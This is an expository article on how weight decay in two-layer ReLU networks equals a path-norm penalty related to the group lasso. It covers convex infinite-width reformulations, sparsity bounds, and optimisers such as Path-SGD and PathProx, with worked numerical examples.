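# Path-norm and group-lasso penalties in two-layer ReLU networks: convex training and what it says about generalisation

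## Two-layer ReLU networks, weight decay and the puzzle of generalisation

A two-layer ReLU network is a weighted sum of neurons, each of which outputs either zero or a linear function of the input. With enough neurons, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. It is also simple enough to analyse exactly, which is why much of the theory of neural networks starts from it.

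People commonly train two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This amounts to a penalty on the path norm, which is the size of each neuron's output weight times the length of its input weight vector, summed over the neurons. The path norm lets us write training as a convex problem closely related to the group lasso, which statisticians use to discard whole groups of variables at once. It may also explain why networks with many more weights than they need still predict well on new data.

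### The network and its training problem

Let x be an input made of d numbers, and let m be the number of neurons, also known as the width. The network computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j (w_j·x + b_j)₊,

where j runs from 1 to m and (z)₊ = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Neuron j has a vector w_j of d input weights, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j.

In an example with d = 2 and m = 2, the first neuron has w_1 = (3, 4), b_1 = −2 and v_1 = 1, and the second has w_2 = (0, −2), b_2 = 1 and v_2 = −3. At x = (1, 1), the first neuron outputs 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The second receives −2 + 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so f(x) = 1·5 − 3·0 = 5. At x = (0, 0), the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so f(x) = −3. The function is piecewise linear and bends only along the two lines where a neuron switches on or off.

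Training means choosing the weights and biases to fit n examples, each an input x_i with a target y_i. With weight decay the quantity to minimise is

Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + (λ/2) Σ_j (v_j² + ‖w_j‖²).

Here ℓ is a loss that measures the error on one example, ‖w_j‖ is Euclidean length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the small network above, the squared weights add up to 39, so λ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.95. The penalty does not include the biases. Some authors instead append a constant 1 to every input and treat the bias as one more weight, so weight decay penalises it too.

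The goal of training is a model that does well on new data, and a low training loss does not guarantee this. A program that memorises its examples has zero training error but may do no better than guessing on anything else. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data.

Classical theory gives a reason to expect this gap to widen with the network. The argument, as Neyshabur (2017) sets it out in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, starts by counting. If a computer stores each of p weights in b bits, the architecture can represent at most 2^(bp) different functions. For any one function fixed in advance, the training error is an average of independent terms and rarely strays far from the true error. Adding up the chances of failure over all the functions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the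 gap in error rate is at most

√[(b p ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

The guarantee weakens as p grows. For an overparameterised network, one with more weights than training examples, it is worthless.

### Why training is not a convex problem

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Convexity matters because any point where the slope of a convex function is zero is a global minimum. The training objective of a network is not convex, for two reasons that appear even with one neuron, one input and no bias.

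Suppose the only example is x = 1 with target y = 1, and the loss is ½(v(w)₊ − 1)². The weights w = 2, v = ½ fit it perfectly, and so do w = ½, v = 2. At their midpoint, w = v = 1.25, the network outputs 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.16. The loss is therefore not convex in the weights. This happens because the output depends on the product of the two weights.

The ReLU causes a separate problem. If v is fixed at 1, the neuron is off for every negative w and the loss is constant at ½. The gradient there is zero, so a descent method that starts at a negative w doesn't move, although w = 1 would bring the loss to zero.

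Fixing the input weights and biases and training only the output weights removes both problems, because the output is then linear in v and any convex loss is convex in v. Training is hard because we also have to learn the input weights and biases. Zeger and Pilanci, in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, a tutorial on the convex approach, point out that training without a penalty is NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm. That result does not cover training with weight decay, so it does not rule out the convex programs.

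### Lasso and group lasso

Linear models show most clearly what different penalties do. Let A be a table of data with one row per example and one column per variable, and let z be the vector of coefficients, so that the predictions are Az. The lasso minimises ½‖Az − y‖² + λ Σ_k |z_k|, and it typically sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The group lasso, due to Yuan and Lin, sorts the variables into groups beforehand and minimises

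½‖Az − y‖² + λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖,

where z_g is the block of coefficients belonging to group g. The lengths are not squared. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, describe the effect: a whole group may drop out of the model, but a group that stays in keeps all its coefficients. With one variable per group, the method is the ordinary lasso.

To see why the missing square matters, take a single group whose columns in A are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one). Let s be the least-squares solution, that is, the best coefficients without a penalty. Up to a constant, the problem is then to minimise ½‖z − s‖² plus the penalty.

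With a squared penalty (λ/2)‖z‖², setting the derivative to zero gives z = s/(1 + λ). This is smaller than s but never zero, however large λ is. With the unsquared penalty λ‖z‖, the same step gives z = (1 − λ/‖s‖)s, which is only possible if ‖s‖ is greater than λ. Otherwise the minimum is at z = 0. For s = (3, 4), which has length 5, the two penalties leave blocks of these lengths:

| λ | Squared penalty | Unsquared penalty |
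|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0 |

The difference comes from how the two penalties grow near zero. Moving z a small distance t from zero towards s improves the fit by about t‖s‖. The squared penalty adds only λt²/2, which is less than the improvement when t is small enough, so some movement always lowers the objective. The unsquared penalty adds λt, so if λ is at least ‖s‖, no step lowers the objective.

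Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives the general rule behind this. The length of a vector has no gradient at zero. It has a set of subgradients instead, the slopes of the linear functions that touch it there from below, and these fill the unit ball. A convex function is at its minimum exactly where zero is one of its subgradients, and at zero this condition is ‖s‖ ≤ λ. When there are several groups, the block for group g is zero if A_gᵀr is shorter than λ, where A_g contains the group's columns and r is the residual left by the other groups. Friedman and colleagues state the test without requiring orthonormal columns.

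In a neural network the natural group is a neuron, since a neuron whose weights are all zero has no effect on the output. Weight decay can remove whole neurons, even though a squared penalty normally only shrinks weights. This is because a neuron's input and output weights multiply, so their two squared penalties together act like one unsquared penalty.

### The 2014 width experiment

Interest in norms as an explanation for generalisation owes much to a short paper by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. They used 50,000 training examples from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10. The networks had ten outputs, one per class, and no biases. Training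 used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, and no weight decay or other explicit penalty.

On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough to bring the training error to zero. Wider networks could not fit the training data any better, but their test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the examples. The textbook expectation is that test error starts to rise once training error reaches zero.

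The counting bound shows how far classical theory is from explaining this. A network with 100 inputs, ten outputs and 32 neurons has 32 × 110 = 3,520 weights. At 32 bits per weight, the bound on the gap is about 0.88, which allows almost any error rate. At 455 neurons, the weights outnumber the 50,000 examples and the bound is about 3.3, which rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

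Neyshabur and colleagues also tested simpler explanations, in most runs using subsets of only 2,000 training images and averaging over five repetitions. To check whether wider networks did better just because they could represent the true labels more accurately, they trained a tiny network (4 neurons for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all the data, including the test images, and replaced every label with that network's prediction. Any network at least as wide could now represent the labels perfectly, yet test error still fell with width after training error had reached zero. They then changed 5 percent of these labels at random, to add noise that the larger networks could fit. There was no significant overfitting, and extra width still helped.

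Batch conjugate gradient, an optimiser without random batches, gave almost identical behaviour, so the randomness of the training method was not responsible. Adding weight decay improved test error slightly but did not remove the benefit of width. The evidence comes from two image collections and one architecture, and 5 percent is a low level of noise, but it is enough to show that something other than the number of neurons limited overfitting in these networks.

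### Norm in place of width

Neyshabur and colleagues proposed that the optimiser tended to find solutions of low complexity, possibly measured by a norm of the weights. This would be consistent with wider networks generalising better. A wide network can always copy a narrow one by setting its spare neurons to zero, so adding neurons never raises the smallest norm needed to fit the data. On this view, the ideal model has infinitely many neurons and a limit on the norm of their weights. But they did not measure any norm in their trained networks, and they wrote that they did not know what the hidden complexity was.

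They argued by analogy with a case that researchers already understood. Without the ReLU, and with several outputs so that v_j becomes a vector, the network multiplies its input by the matrix M = Σ_j v_j w_jᵀ. Limiting the width to m keeps the rank of M (the number of independent directions it uses) to at most m. Learning under a rank limit is computationally intractable for most losses.

The alternative is to allow any width and penalise the squared weights. The minimum of ½ Σ_j (‖v_j‖² + ‖w_j‖²) over all factorisations of M is the trace norm of M, which is the sum of its singular values. The singular values are the factors by which M stretches space along its principal directions. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1 has rank 2 and trace norm 3.1. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value, 10, has rank 1 and trace norm 10, so it is simpler than the first by rank but more complex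 by trace norm.

The trace norm is convex and has generalisation guarantees. If the factorisation is wide enough, local search over the weights reaches a global minimum of the penalised problem. The trace norm is also a lasso penalty on the singular values, so squared penalties on the two factors become an unsquared penalty on their product. Neyshabur later added a result by Gunasekar and colleagues: with small initial weights and small steps, gradient descent on such factorisations tended towards the solution of minimum trace norm without any penalty. These results do not automatically carry over to networks with ReLUs.

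Later work has both supported and complicated the proposal. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared trained networks with randomly drawn networks that made no training errors. On a training set of 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens, small convolutional networks trained from well-scaled initial weights reached 96.3 percent test accuracy, against 82.8 percent for the random ones. Extra width improved the trained networks but made little difference to the random ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from the optimiser, at least on very small training sets.

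Yet 82.8 percent is far better than guessing. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that if a smaller network explains the data, weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training set generalise, given enough examples. Neyshabur and colleagues, by contrast, had written that most global minima of a large network's training error would overfit badly. Apart from logarithmic factors, the new error bound is proportional to the product of both networks' widths and depths, divided by the number of examples, n. This is a real gain for deep networks, but in a two-layer network the number of weights also grows in proportion to width, so the bound is of little use once weights outnumber examples. It also does not imply that widening the network should help.

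Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that generalisation in deep networks was ever very mysterious. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, can fit pure noise exactly and still give sensible curves on structured data. Wilson argues that such models all combine a flexible set of functions with a soft preference for simple ones. The path norm would be one way to express that preference for ReLU networks, though Wilson does not single it out.

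The path norm raises three separate questions. The first is whether the convex rewriting is correct, meaning that it has the same optimal value as the original training problem and that its solution yields an optimal network. This can be settled mathematically. The second is whether the rewriting is usable, which depends on how large the convex program becomes on real data and how long it takes to solve. A correct program may still be too large to run on 50,000 images. The third is whether the norm explains generalisation. This is partly an empirical question, since it requires measuring the norm in trained networks and comparing it with their test error. Even a program that finds the optimal network quickly may not explain why that network predicts well.

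## Rewriting weight decay as a path norm

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function but have very different weight decay penalties. Minimising the training objective selects the version of the function with the smallest penalty, and that penalty is the path norm. The short proof relies on a scaling property of ReLU that some other activations lack. The result applies to the minimum of the objective, which real training may not reach.

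### Rescaling a neuron

For any positive number c, the ReLU satisfies (cz)₊ = c(z)₊. We can therefore multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by c and divide its output weight by c without changing the function:

(v_j/c)(c w_j·x + c b_j)₊ = v_j (w_j·x + b_j)₊.

The bias has to scale with the input weights, or the neuron would switch on at a different place. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) points out that, because of this rescaling, one function has weight settings of arbitrarily large norm.

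Suppose first that the biases are free, meaning that the penalty ignores them. Leaving out the factor λ, neuron j adds (‖w_j‖² + v_j²)/2 to the penalty. Since (‖w_j‖ − |v_j|)² is never negative,

(‖w_j‖² + v_j²)/2 ≥ ‖w_j‖ |v_j|.

This is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, with equality only when ‖w_j‖ = |v_j|. Rescaling changes the left side but not the right, because c cancels in the product. Choosing c = √(|v_j|/‖w_j‖) makes the two lengths equal, so the product is the smallest penalty the neuron can have.

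A neuron with w = (3, 4) and v = 0.2 has a w of length 5, so its decay term is (25 + 0.04)/2 = 12.52 and its path term is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The decay term is smallest at c = √(0.2/5) = 0.2, which gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 1. It is then (1 + 1)/2 = 1, equal to the path term. At c = 0.1, w has length 0.5 and v = 2, and the decay term rises to 2.125.

The same reasoning applies to the whole training objective. For any weights, the loss plus weight decay is at least as large as the loss plus λ Σ_j ‖w_j‖|v_j|. Rescaling every neuron to balance its weights makes the two equal without changing the loss. The two objectives therefore have the same minimum value, and any network that minimises the path-norm objective also minimises the weight decay objective once its neurons are balanced. Neyshabur and colleagues included this proof in their 2014 paper on width. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues,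 2022) traces the idea back to a 1998 paper by Grandvalet.

Balance also holds at every local minimum of the weight decay objective. If a neuron's two lengths differed, a slight rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the loss.

If biases are unpenalised, a neuron with w_j = 0 and a positive bias outputs the constant v_j b_j and has zero path norm. Raising b_j and shrinking |v_j| with their product fixed brings the neuron's decay term arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero. The two objectives still have the same infimum, but the weight decay objective may not attain it. Adding an unpenalised constant to the network's output avoids the problem.

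### One magnitude per neuron

We can now describe each neuron by a direction u_j = w_j/‖w_j‖, an offset t_j = b_j/‖w_j‖ and a single magnitude a_j = v_j‖w_j‖. The network becomes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j (u_j·x + t_j)₊,

and its path norm is Σ_j |a_j|. If the directions and offsets are fixed, this is an ordinary lasso with one variable per neuron. With the loss ½(f(x_i) − y_i)², the condition given earlier for a zero block becomes, for neuron j,

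|Σ_i r_i (u_j·x_i + t_j)₊| ≤ λ,

where r_i is the error that the other neurons leave on example i. The full problem, in which training also finds the directions and offsets, is still not convex.

One neuron of magnitude 1 has the same path norm as two identical neurons of magnitude 0.5. To favour the smaller network, Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, raise each product of weights to a power p between 0 and 1. At p = ½ the penalty is 1 for the single neuron and 1.41 for the pair. They prove that with one input, free biases and a free linear term, every network that fits n examples with the smallest such penalty needs at most n − 2 neurons, whereas the plain path norm also has minimisers with arbitrarily many. With several inputs, a small enough p gives the fewest nonzero input weights and biases, but how small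 p must be depends on the data. Unlike the path norm, this penalty is not convex in the magnitudes.

### Variants of the path norm

Measuring the length of w_j by ‖w_j‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, gives the ℓ1 path norm. For w = (3, 4) and v = 0.2 it is 1.4. The name "path norm" comes from this version, which is the sum of the absolute products of the two weights on each path from an input through a neuron to the output. Rotating the input space can change the ℓ1 path norm but not the Euclidean one. Penalising the ℓ1 version can also set single input weights to zero, whereas penalising the Euclidean version tends to remove whole neurons.

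Both versions of the path norm limit how fast f can change. If x moves a Euclidean distance ε, f changes by at most ε times the Euclidean path norm. If no coordinate of x moves by more than ε, f changes by at most ε times the ℓ1 path norm. Biswas (2024), in *Hidden Synergy*, uses this second bound to justify penalising the ℓ1 path norm. Biases do not enter either bound because they do not vary with the input.

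Ordinary weight decay gives only the Euclidean version of the path norm. Other versions require a different penalty in place of the squared penalty on w_j. *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) replaces the Euclidean length with any continuous weighting that grows in proportion to w_j and is zero only for neurons that output nothing. The rescaling argument then works as before.

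With several outputs, v_j is a vector and the penalty becomes Σ_j ‖w_j‖‖v_j‖. For fixed directions, this is a group lasso in which each group holds one neuron's output weights, and it encourages outputs to share neurons. Suppose two outputs use the same unit direction with weights 3 and 4. The penalty is 5 if they share one neuron and 7 if they use separate neurons. Under the ℓ1 path norm, sharing does not change the penalty.

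"Group lasso" has another meaning in this field. In the finite convex programs used for training, each group is a block of input weights for one activation pattern, which is the set of training examples that switch a neuron on.

Unequal decay on the two layers changes less than one might expect. If λ₁ multiplies the squared input weights and λ₂ the squared output weights, then

(λ₁‖w_j‖² + λ₂v_j²)/2 ≥ √(λ₁λ₂) ‖w_j‖|v_j|.

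The result is the same path norm with strength √(λ₁λ₂). With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.0001, the strength is 0.001, and at the minimum each neuron's output weight has ten times the magnitude of its input weight vector. If either strength is zero, the penalty has no effect on the function, because each neuron's penalised weights can be scaled towards zero and its unpenalised weights scaled up to compensate.

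If weight decay includes the biases, the length of w_j becomes √(‖w_j‖² + b_j²). The penalty on a neuron, written in terms of its direction and offset, is then |a_j|√(1 + t_j²) instead of |a_j|. The offset t_j determines how far from the origin the neuron bends the function, so bends farther from the origin are penalised more. This affects which function training selects.

### Group norms and path regularisers

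Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, place these penalties in a larger family. They take the p-norm of the weights entering each unit and then the q-norm of the results over all units, including the output:

μ_{p,q} = [Σ_units (Σ_incoming |weight|^p)^(q/p)]^(1/q).

Setting p = q = 2 and squaring gives the sum of squared weights. Setting q = ∞ gives the largest incoming norm of any unit. A related measure, γ_{p,q}, computes the norm separately for each layer and multiplies the layers together. For a two-layer network with one output and no biases, γ_{p,∞} is the largest ‖w_j‖_p times ‖v‖_p, where v lists all the output weights. Their path regulariser is

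φ_p = (Σ_j |v_j|^p ‖w_j‖_p^p)^(1/p).

We minimise each measure over all the weights that represent a given function. For layered networks of any depth, the smallest φ_p then equals the smallest γ_{p,∞}, but this equality can fail if some connections skip layers. For two layers, the smallest sum of squared weights is twice the smallest Euclidean path norm.

The measures can differ widely for particular weights. The two-neuron network from the earlier ReLU illustration has w_1 = (3, 4), b_1 = −2, v_1 = 1 and w_2 = (0, −2), b_2 = 1, v_2 = −3. Ignoring the biases, φ_1 is 7 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 13, but γ_{1,∞} is 7 × (1 + 3) = 28. Rescaling both neurons so that ‖w_j‖₁ = 1 reduces γ_{1,∞} to 13 as well. Other measures of the original weights are as follows.

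| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Half the sum of squared weights | 19.5 |
| ℓ1 path norm (φ_1), free biases | 13 |
| Euclidean path norm, penalised biases | 12.09 |
| Euclidean path norm, free biases | 11 |
| φ_2, free biases | 7.81 |

The path regulariser φ_2 squares each neuron's contribution before adding, so it differs from the Euclidean path norm despite the similar name. Splitting a neuron of magnitude 1 into 100 equal neurons leaves the Euclidean path norm at 1 but reduces φ_2 to 0.1.

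### Where the equivalence breaks down

The rescaling argument only works for activations whose output scales with their input. Leaky ReLU and the absolute value qualify, but the sigmoid and the ramp min(max(0, z), 1) do not. For example, the ramp outputs 1 at z = 2 and still outputs 1 after we double the input weights, so halving the output weight cuts the neuron's contribution in half.

Powers of the ReLU give a different penalty. If the activation is (z)₊^k, multiplying w_j by c requires dividing v_j by c^k. This rescaling leaves s_j = |v_j|‖w_j‖^k fixed, and a theorem by Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026), in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers*, implies that the smallest decay term is proportional to s_j^(2/(k+1)). For the squared ReLU the exponent is ⅔, so weight decay favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones. Using the unsquared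 penalty with such activations requires adding it directly, as *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) does.

Stopping early is a more common problem. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies two-layer networks in which every weight and bias decays and training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Because rescaling does not affect the loss, the loss gradient changes ‖w_j‖² + b_j² and v_j² at equal rates, so only the decay changes the difference between them. This difference shrinks like e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. With λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 50,000 steps to fall by a factor of 2.7. A network that starts balanced stays balanced. Otherwise, training may stop while the decay term is still well above the path norm, in which case the sum of squared weights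 is a poor substitute for measuring the path norm itself.

Weight decay still favours small norms when λ is very small. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* proves that as λ goes to zero, minimisers of the penalised objective approach weights of the smallest norm among those that minimise the loss, when such weights exist. But the time needed to balance the neurons grows like 1/λ, so early stopping is a bigger problem when λ is small.

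Adaptive optimisers change the penalty. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. AdamW, a widely used version, applies weight decay outside this division by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size. This multiplication is accurate enough. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes it as the first-order approximation to 1/(1 + ηλ), the exact shrinkage for a squared penalty.

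AdamW divides the gradient for each weight k by s_k, an estimate of that gradient's size. Where AdamW settles, the loss gradient on weight k is therefore about −λ s_k w_k, whereas plain weight decay would give −λ w_k. In effect, each weight has its own penalty strength, which changes during training, so there is no reason to expect AdamW to minimise a path norm with one fixed λ.

### Path-SGD

Even without a penalty, plain gradient descent treats rescaled copies of a network differently. Take the neuron with w = (3, 4), v = 0.2 and no bias, which outputs 1 at the input x = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the loss falls by one unit for each unit increase in output. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 lengthens w from 5 to 5.02 and raises v from 0.2 to 0.7, so the output rises to 3.51. In the balanced copy, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 1, the same step raises both the length of w and v from 1 to 1.1,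 so the output rises to 1.21.

*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) introduces an optimiser that avoids this. For a two-layer network with one output and p = 2, it divides the gradient for w_j by v_j² and the gradient for v_j by ‖w_j‖². In the example, the unbalanced neuron's lengths become 5.5 and 0.22, so both copies now output 1.21. The optimiser uses the path regulariser to measure the size of each step, rather than adding a path norm to the objective.

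They tested Path-SGD on four image datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. They unbalanced networks by picking 2,000 neurons at random, allowing repeats, and rescaling them by large random factors. This badly harmed training with stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, an adaptive method, but left Path-SGD's training curves unchanged. From balanced starting weights, Path-SGD often trained faster and sometimes had considerably lower test error, though stochastic gradient descent did slightly better on CIFAR-100 without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). The extra computation per batch is roughly that of processing one more example.

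Neyshabur later extended the method to recurrent networks. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, also use rescaling to speed up training, but they choose the scale of the weights instead of changing the gradient updates.

### PathProx and its successors

The equivalence suggests training on the path norm directly. Weight decay multiplies weights by a factor just below 1, so gradient descent rarely produces the exact zeros that the lasso form predicts. Yang and colleagues designed PathProx to produce them. At each step it

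1. takes a gradient step on w_j using the loss alone, then rescales w_j to length 1;
2. takes a gradient step on v_j, giving a vector z;
3. replaces z with (1 − ηλ/‖z‖)z, or with zero if ‖z‖ is at most ηλ.

The last operation is a proximal step, which minimises the sum of the penalty and a term that grows with the distance from z. It applies the same shrinkage as the group lasso does to a block of coefficients. In deeper networks, PathProx pairs consecutive layers and also balances the path norm between pairs. With suitable step sizes and bounded weights, PathProx's limit points are stationary points, which need not be global minima.

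Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary weight decay on fully connected networks for MNIST and on VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They tuned λ and the step size separately for each method and averaged the results over four runs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard errors.

| Data | Weight decay | PathProx | Units still active with PathProx |
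|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 90.87 ± 0.10 | 91.46 ± 0.11 | 99.9% |
| MNIST, full | 98.29 ± 0.03 | 98.21 ± 0.07 | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.41 ± 0.10 | 90.79 ± 0.06 | 48.3% |
| SVHN | 94.68 ± 0.12 | 95.51 ± 0.12 | 44.0% |

Weight decay left every unit active in all four cases. PathProx's gains in accuracy are small and do not appear on full MNIST, but on the convolutional networks it removed more than half the units without losing accuracy. Since the two objectives have the same global minima, the results must differ because of where each method stops and because the methods were tuned separately. On the small MNIST set, for example, the chosen λ was ten times larger for weight decay than for PathProx.

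Two control experiments suggest that the proximal step accounts for most of the improvement. Ordinary gradient descent was no faster on the path-norm objective than on weight decay, so rewriting the penalty did not help by itself. Fixing the length of w_j while keeping weight decay gave 90.31 percent on CIFAR-10, slightly below plain weight decay. These networks all had more than two layers, so the experiments provide little evidence about how PathProx performs on two-layer networks, where the theory is most complete.

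Other researchers have used the ℓ1 path norm. In *1-Path-Norm Regularization of Deep Neural Networks*, it outperformed weight decay on fully connected networks and made them more robust to wrong labels. Proximal training helped most when labels were noisy. Biswas reduced the computation the norm needs by giving all input weight vectors in a layer the same ℓ1 length g, so that in a two-layer network with one output the norm is |g| Σ_j |v_j|.

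Kulick and colleagues adapted PathProx to shrink trained networks one layer at a time. They include the bias when normalising w_j, which corresponds to weight decay with penalised biases. They normalise only once per layer because they found that repeating this during training can worsen results. On a two-spiral classification task, their method removed 93.0 percent of 200 hidden neurons while keeping validation accuracy above 90 percent. A conventional group lasso on the input weights removed 94.9 percent.

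The new method was easier to tune. In a second test, Kulick and colleagues trained networks with two to eight hidden layers to learn a function built from six ReLU neurons, using 28 penalty strengths. They counted a run as collapsed if the network lost at least 95 percent of its neurons or its test error more than tripled. This happened in 23 to 28 percent of runs with their method and 29 to 38 percent with the conventional group lasso. Their method also gave useful intermediate sizes over a wider range of penalty strengths. With eight layers and equal computing time, the range was no longer wider, but the collapse rate was still lower, at 14 percent against 38 percent. The conventional penalty omits the output weights and so is not equivalent to weight decay, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proximal step.

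## Making the problem convex by allowing infinitely many neurons

The path-norm problem would be an ordinary lasso if the network's directions were fixed instead of learned. We can fix them by including every possible direction from the start and using the penalty to select among them. The new problem has infinitely many variables, but it is convex. At least one of its solutions is an ordinary network with at most n + 1 neurons, although finding that network can still be very hard.

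We assume that the network has no biases, or that its biases are penalised weights on a constant input of 1. We can then write a neuron as (u·x)₊, with u of length 1. We treat unpenalised biases separately.

### A network as a measure

A measure is a way of spreading weight over a set. A probability distribution, for example, spreads a total weight of 1, all of it positive. A signed measure can also place negative weight. Here the set is the sphere of unit directions, and a signed measure μ assigns output weight to them. The weight may sit in lumps at single directions or spread smoothly over a region. The network becomes

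f(x) = ∫ (u·x)₊ dμ(u).

A network with m neurons is a measure with m lumps, of size a_j at direction u_j, and the integral is then the sum Σ_j a_j (u_j·x)₊. The total variation ‖μ‖ is the total amount of weight, counting negative weight as positive. For a network with m neurons in distinct directions it equals Σ_j |a_j|, which is the path norm. Training now means minimising

Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ‖μ‖.

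This is convex in μ, because f(x_i) is linear in μ (adding two measures adds their outputs) and the total variation is a norm.

In the earlier one-neuron example, with x = 1 and y = 1, there is one input and no bias, so the only directions are +1 and −1 and a measure is two numbers, a₊ and a₋. The loss is ½(a₊ − 1)². The weights w = 2, v = ½ and the weights w = ½, v = 2 were separate minima, but both now correspond to the single point a₊ = 1. A negative w becomes weight on the direction −1, and descent no longer gets stuck there because a₊ is a separate variable that can grow from zero.

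Limiting the width would make the problem nonconvex. The average of two ten-neuron networks generally has twenty neurons, so the measures with at most ten point masses do not form a convex set. Allowing every measure gives a convex relaxation, whose optimal value cannot be higher than that of the width-limited problem but could be lower.

### Why n + 1 neurons are enough

The loss depends on the network only through its outputs on the n training examples. A single neuron with direction u and magnitude 1 produces the outputs

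φ(u) = ((u·x_1)₊, …, (u·x_n)₊),

which is a point in n-dimensional space. Let K be the convex hull of all the points φ(u) and −φ(u), meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. A measure with total variation τ mixes these points in proportions that add up to τ, so its outputs lie in τK, the set K enlarged by a factor τ. Conversely, some measure with total variation at most τ produces each point of τK. The smallest path norm that fits the targets exactly is therefore the smallest τ for which τK contains y. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, call this quantity the neural gauge. Kumar and Haupt (2020), in *Convexifying Sparse Interpolation with Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, arrive at the same geometry for free biases. In that case K extends to infinity in the direction (1, …, 1), because constant outputs cost nothing.

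With two training inputs, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1), and no biases, φ(u) is u with its negative entries replaced by zero. K consists of a quarter disc of radius 1 at the upper right, its mirror image at the lower left, and two triangles between them. The targets y = (3, 4) lie in the direction of the curved edge, where K reaches distance 1 from the origin, so τ = 5. One neuron with direction (0.6, 0.8) and magnitude 5 fits them. The targets y = (3, −4) lie in the direction of the straight edge from (1, 0) to (0, −1), so τ = 7. Fitting them requires two neurons, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and magnitudes 3 and −4.

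Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, compare this geometry with that of the lasso. Lasso solutions are sparse because the set of coefficients with ℓ1 norm at most 1 has its corners on the coordinate axes, whatever the data. The extreme points of K likewise produce sparse solutions, but their positions depend on the training inputs.

Carathéodory's theorem limits the number of neurons needed. It states that any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of the set. In the plane, for example, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. Suppose an optimal measure has total variation τ and produces outputs z. Then z/τ lies in K, so it is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points ±φ(u_j). Scaling this average by τ gives a network with at most n + 1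 neurons, which is also optimal because it has the same training outputs and a path norm no larger than τ.

Pilanci and Ergen credit this result to Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), whose *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces* extended the lasso to measures and proved that it still gives sparse solutions. In fact n neurons are enough, because z/τ must lie on the boundary of K (otherwise τ could be smaller), and a flat face on the boundary has at most n − 1 dimensions.

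The critical width is the number of neurons in the smallest optimal network. At or above that width, the finite network and the convex problem have the same optimal value. Below it, the finite network's optimal value may be higher. In the example with targets (3, −4), the loss ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² and λ = 1, the best objective is 8 with one neuron and 6 with two or more. For the targets (3, 4), the critical width is 1. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find an optimal network, even at or above the critical width.

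### When every solution is sparse

Carathéodory's theorem guarantees at least one solution with few neurons. Depending on the biases, there may also be solutions with more neurons, or even a continuous distribution of them.

Two neurons with the same activation pattern and output weights of the same sign can be merged into one by adding their directions, each scaled by the neuron's magnitude. The outputs on the training examples stay the same because the two neurons were either both on or both off for each example. By the triangle inequality, the path norm falls unless the two directions are identical. In the example above, two neurons with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each of magnitude 5, have outputs that sum to (7, 7). The merged neuron gives the same outputs with magnitude 9.9 instead of a total of 10.

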